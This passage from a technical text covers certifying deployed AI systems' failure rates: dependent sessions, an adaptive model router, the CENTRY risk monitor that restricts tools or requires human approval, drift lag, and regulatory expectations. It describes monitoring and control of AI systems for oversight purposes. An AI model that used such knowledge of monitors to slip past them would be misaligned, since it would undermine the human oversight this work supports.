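Suppose each batch has 100 sessions in a fixed order, and the history includes the outcomes of earlier sessions in the batch. The first session has a conditional risk of 0.1%. The other 99 have a conditional risk of 100% if it fails and zero if it succeeds. The reference bound remains valid for the average of these conditional risks. After 100 batches without a failure, which happens about 90% of the time, the certificate is 0.047% and the running average of the conditional risks is 0.001%. But the provider can't read the certificate as a bound on the failure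 rate of a typical request, which is 0.1%, more than twice the certificate.

The provider would be wrong to assign all 100 sessions in a batch the 0.1% risk known before the batch and count them as 100 separate cases. After 48 batches without a failure, the certificate would be 0.099%, which is below the true 0.1%. About 95% of runs reach that point without a bad batch, so a certificate that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is wrong at least 95% of the time. In the betting game, the gambler's expected wealth grows by about 6% per batch, so the wealth is no longer a supermartingale. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on certifying multi-agent systems, gives the same warning about perfectly dependent outcomes. Even if each task has the correct success rate on its own, the wealth process can lose the supermartingale property that the proof needs.

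The provider can treat each batch as one step and use the share of failed sessions as its loss. The certificate is then valid however sessions within a batch depend on one another, but 100 batches count as only 100 observations. With 10 scattered failures among the 10,000 sessions, the certificate is 4.8%, compared with 0.21% when sessions count separately. To certify 0.01% in this way, the provider needs about 30,000 batches with no failures, or 3 million sessions.

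### A router that adjusts itself

Some systems use running evidence to control their own behaviour. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, study a router that keeps a fast model's answers to easy questions and sends hard ones to a slower "thinking" model that reasons at length. The fast model answers first, with an uncertainty score. If the score is below a threshold, the router usually keeps the answer, but with a small probability it consults the thinking model anyway. The method uses these random checks to estimate how often the two models disagree, weighting them as in the earlier example of random routing.

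For each candidate threshold, a gambler bets that the loss from using the fast model is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The router adopts the highest threshold for which the gambler's wealth has reached $1/\alpha$ at that threshold and all lower ones. If questions come from one fixed distribution, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the risk is below $\varepsilon$ at every step.

For arbitrary streams, Yu and colleagues prove a weaker result, which bounds an average of past conditional risks weighted by the gambler's stakes. Their betting rule lowers the stake as the estimated losses rise and sets it to zero once their average exceeds the tolerance, so the riskiest steps may count least. The weighted average is also computed for the current threshold on all past questions, including those the router handled with a different threshold. The theorem requires a stricter selection rule than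 the one for a fixed distribution. Yu and colleagues recommend the less strict rule in practice, even for changing data, because it kept losses under control in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover that setup.

With a tolerance of 8% and $\alpha=0.1$, the router sent 19% of the questions in one mixed dataset to the thinking model and saved 41% of the tokens, which determine the cost. As questions became harder, the router tightened its threshold and stayed below a tolerance of 5%, while a threshold calibrated on the earlier questions did not. Both models were small versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters each.

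The loss measures disagreement with the thinking model, which serves as the judge. If that model is wrong on 10% of questions, a router with a tolerance of 8% may be wrong on up to 18%.

### Modelling how the risk evolves

None of these guarantees covers the next request without an assumption about drift. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes forecasting risk with a probabilistic model of how it changes. The monitor sees only the AI system's inputs and actions, from which it infers four hidden states. One follows the fast-changing interaction, and the other three represent slowly changing risk from the training data, the hardware and the model. When an estimated risk approaches its budget, the monitor intervenes, for example by restricting tools or requiring human approval.

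The goal is to guarantee that, given the history, all three risks stay within their budgets for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. Banerjee and Raju prove this assuming that the monitor's estimated probabilities of exceeding a budget have only a small calibration error. With $\delta=5\%$, a horizon of 1,000 steps and equal shares for every risk and step, that error can be at most 0.0017 percentage points. Checking so small a probability by counting would take about 180,000 cases without a violation, and nobody can observe the three risks directly.

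Other results also assume much of what a provider would want to find out. The bound on detection delay, for instance, assumes that the monitor knows the new drift from the moment the change begins. Banerjee and Raju state these conditions and warn that some are strong and need to be established for each deployment. They present their numerical example as an illustration, not as a validated risk model. CENTRY shows which assumptions would let a provider use a past record as a forecast, but it does not yet provide evidence that real systems satisfy them.

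### The case for and against continual updating

The main argument for continual updating is that people will look at the data anyway. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships its product when the number looks good enough, which invalidates any certificate for a fixed sample size. Anyone with the log, the prior and posterior, $s$ and $\delta$ can also audit the bound by recomputing it, and no one has to defend a model of user behaviour. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) argues that contracts for individual deployments need a guarantee that holds at every step for each customer's own stream, especially when the model continues to learn in service.

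The argument against it is the lag in the earlier drift example, which grows when people label only a sample of requests. Suppose people have labelled a random 1% of requests and found no failures in 30,000. At $s=1$ the certificate is 0.016%. Then a tool changes, and the risk jumps to 1%. The certificate passes 0.1% only after about 1,700 more labelled requests. By then the assistant has handled about 170,000 requests at the higher risk and failed on about 1,700 of them. Until then, a customer who took the published figure for the current risk would have underestimated it by a factor of at least ten.

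The problem is worse if a pass is never withdrawn. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* explains that certification must "latch", meaning that a pass stays in force, because later data can't undo the evidence having crossed the threshold. Like the lowest certificate so far, a latched pass is reliable only while the system doesn't change.

The certified failure rate also counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. A separate certificate for severe failures avoids this problem, but it needs its own share of $\delta$ and, because such failures are rare, many more labels.

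On balance, continually updating the certificate is worthwhile as a record of past risk, provided that a separate alarm monitors for drift and the published figure includes enough detail to keep readers from misinterpreting it.

### What a certificate has to state

The table shows a hypothetical certificate for the assistant's fourth release, calculated with $s=1$.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | At most 0.042%, from 2 failures in 30,000 labelled requests |
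| Quantity bounded | Average risk per request over the period, with each risk conditional on earlier outcomes, including those in the same batch |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August 2026, 3 million requests |
| Version | Release 4 only, with the model snapshot, prompts, tools and permissions on file |
| Definition of failure | The assistant changes or deletes data without the user's request |
| Source of labels | People check a random 1% of requests, without an automated judge |
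| Error probability | 5% for all releases together, of which 0.25% for this one |
| Drift assumption | None for the past average, and no claim about requests after 31 August |
| Action on alarm | A person approves every action, and the provider withdraws the certificate |

Leaving out an entry can change what the figure means. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether 0.042% describes the assistant now in use or its predecessors, and without the source of labels, they don't know whether to divide by $1-\bar m$. If the provider also makes a claim about the next month, it has to state a cap on drift or a similar assumption and explain why it should hold.

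A specific person needs to be responsible for acting on an alarm. Levy and Berger report a case from the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an agent the staff had built had begun to handle sensitive work. Nobody could say who would notice if it stopped working correctly, or who would be alerted.

### Official monitoring rules

Regulators already expect evidence from AI systems in service, most concretely in medicine. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, summarises the requirements and guidance. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires post-market surveillance and documentation, and non-binding guidance explains how these duties apply alongside the EU AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned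 changes to a device in advance. Its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifecycle is still a non-binding draft.

Mirto and colleagues conclude that these documents make lifecycle evidence, traceability and change control explicit expectations for medical devices that use AI. By that summary, a running certificate would meet only some of the expectations. Its lifecycle evidence is a failure rate that the manufacturer can update at any time. If its entry for the version and the labels is complete, it also helps with traceability, although it doesn't document individual failures or their causes. A count carried over from earlier releases is of little use for change control, which has to establish whether the modified device is acceptable. Sun and colleagues suggest continual validation for this purpose.

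Banerjee and Raju read the EU AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 as emphasising continuous evidence over single snapshots. A certificate that the provider recomputes throughout service fits this aim better than a test before release, but a provider who submits one has few established methods to cite. Of the 262 papers in the review by Mirto and colleagues, 105 mainly evaluate how agents behave, and 14 deal with whether the evidence remains valid over time.
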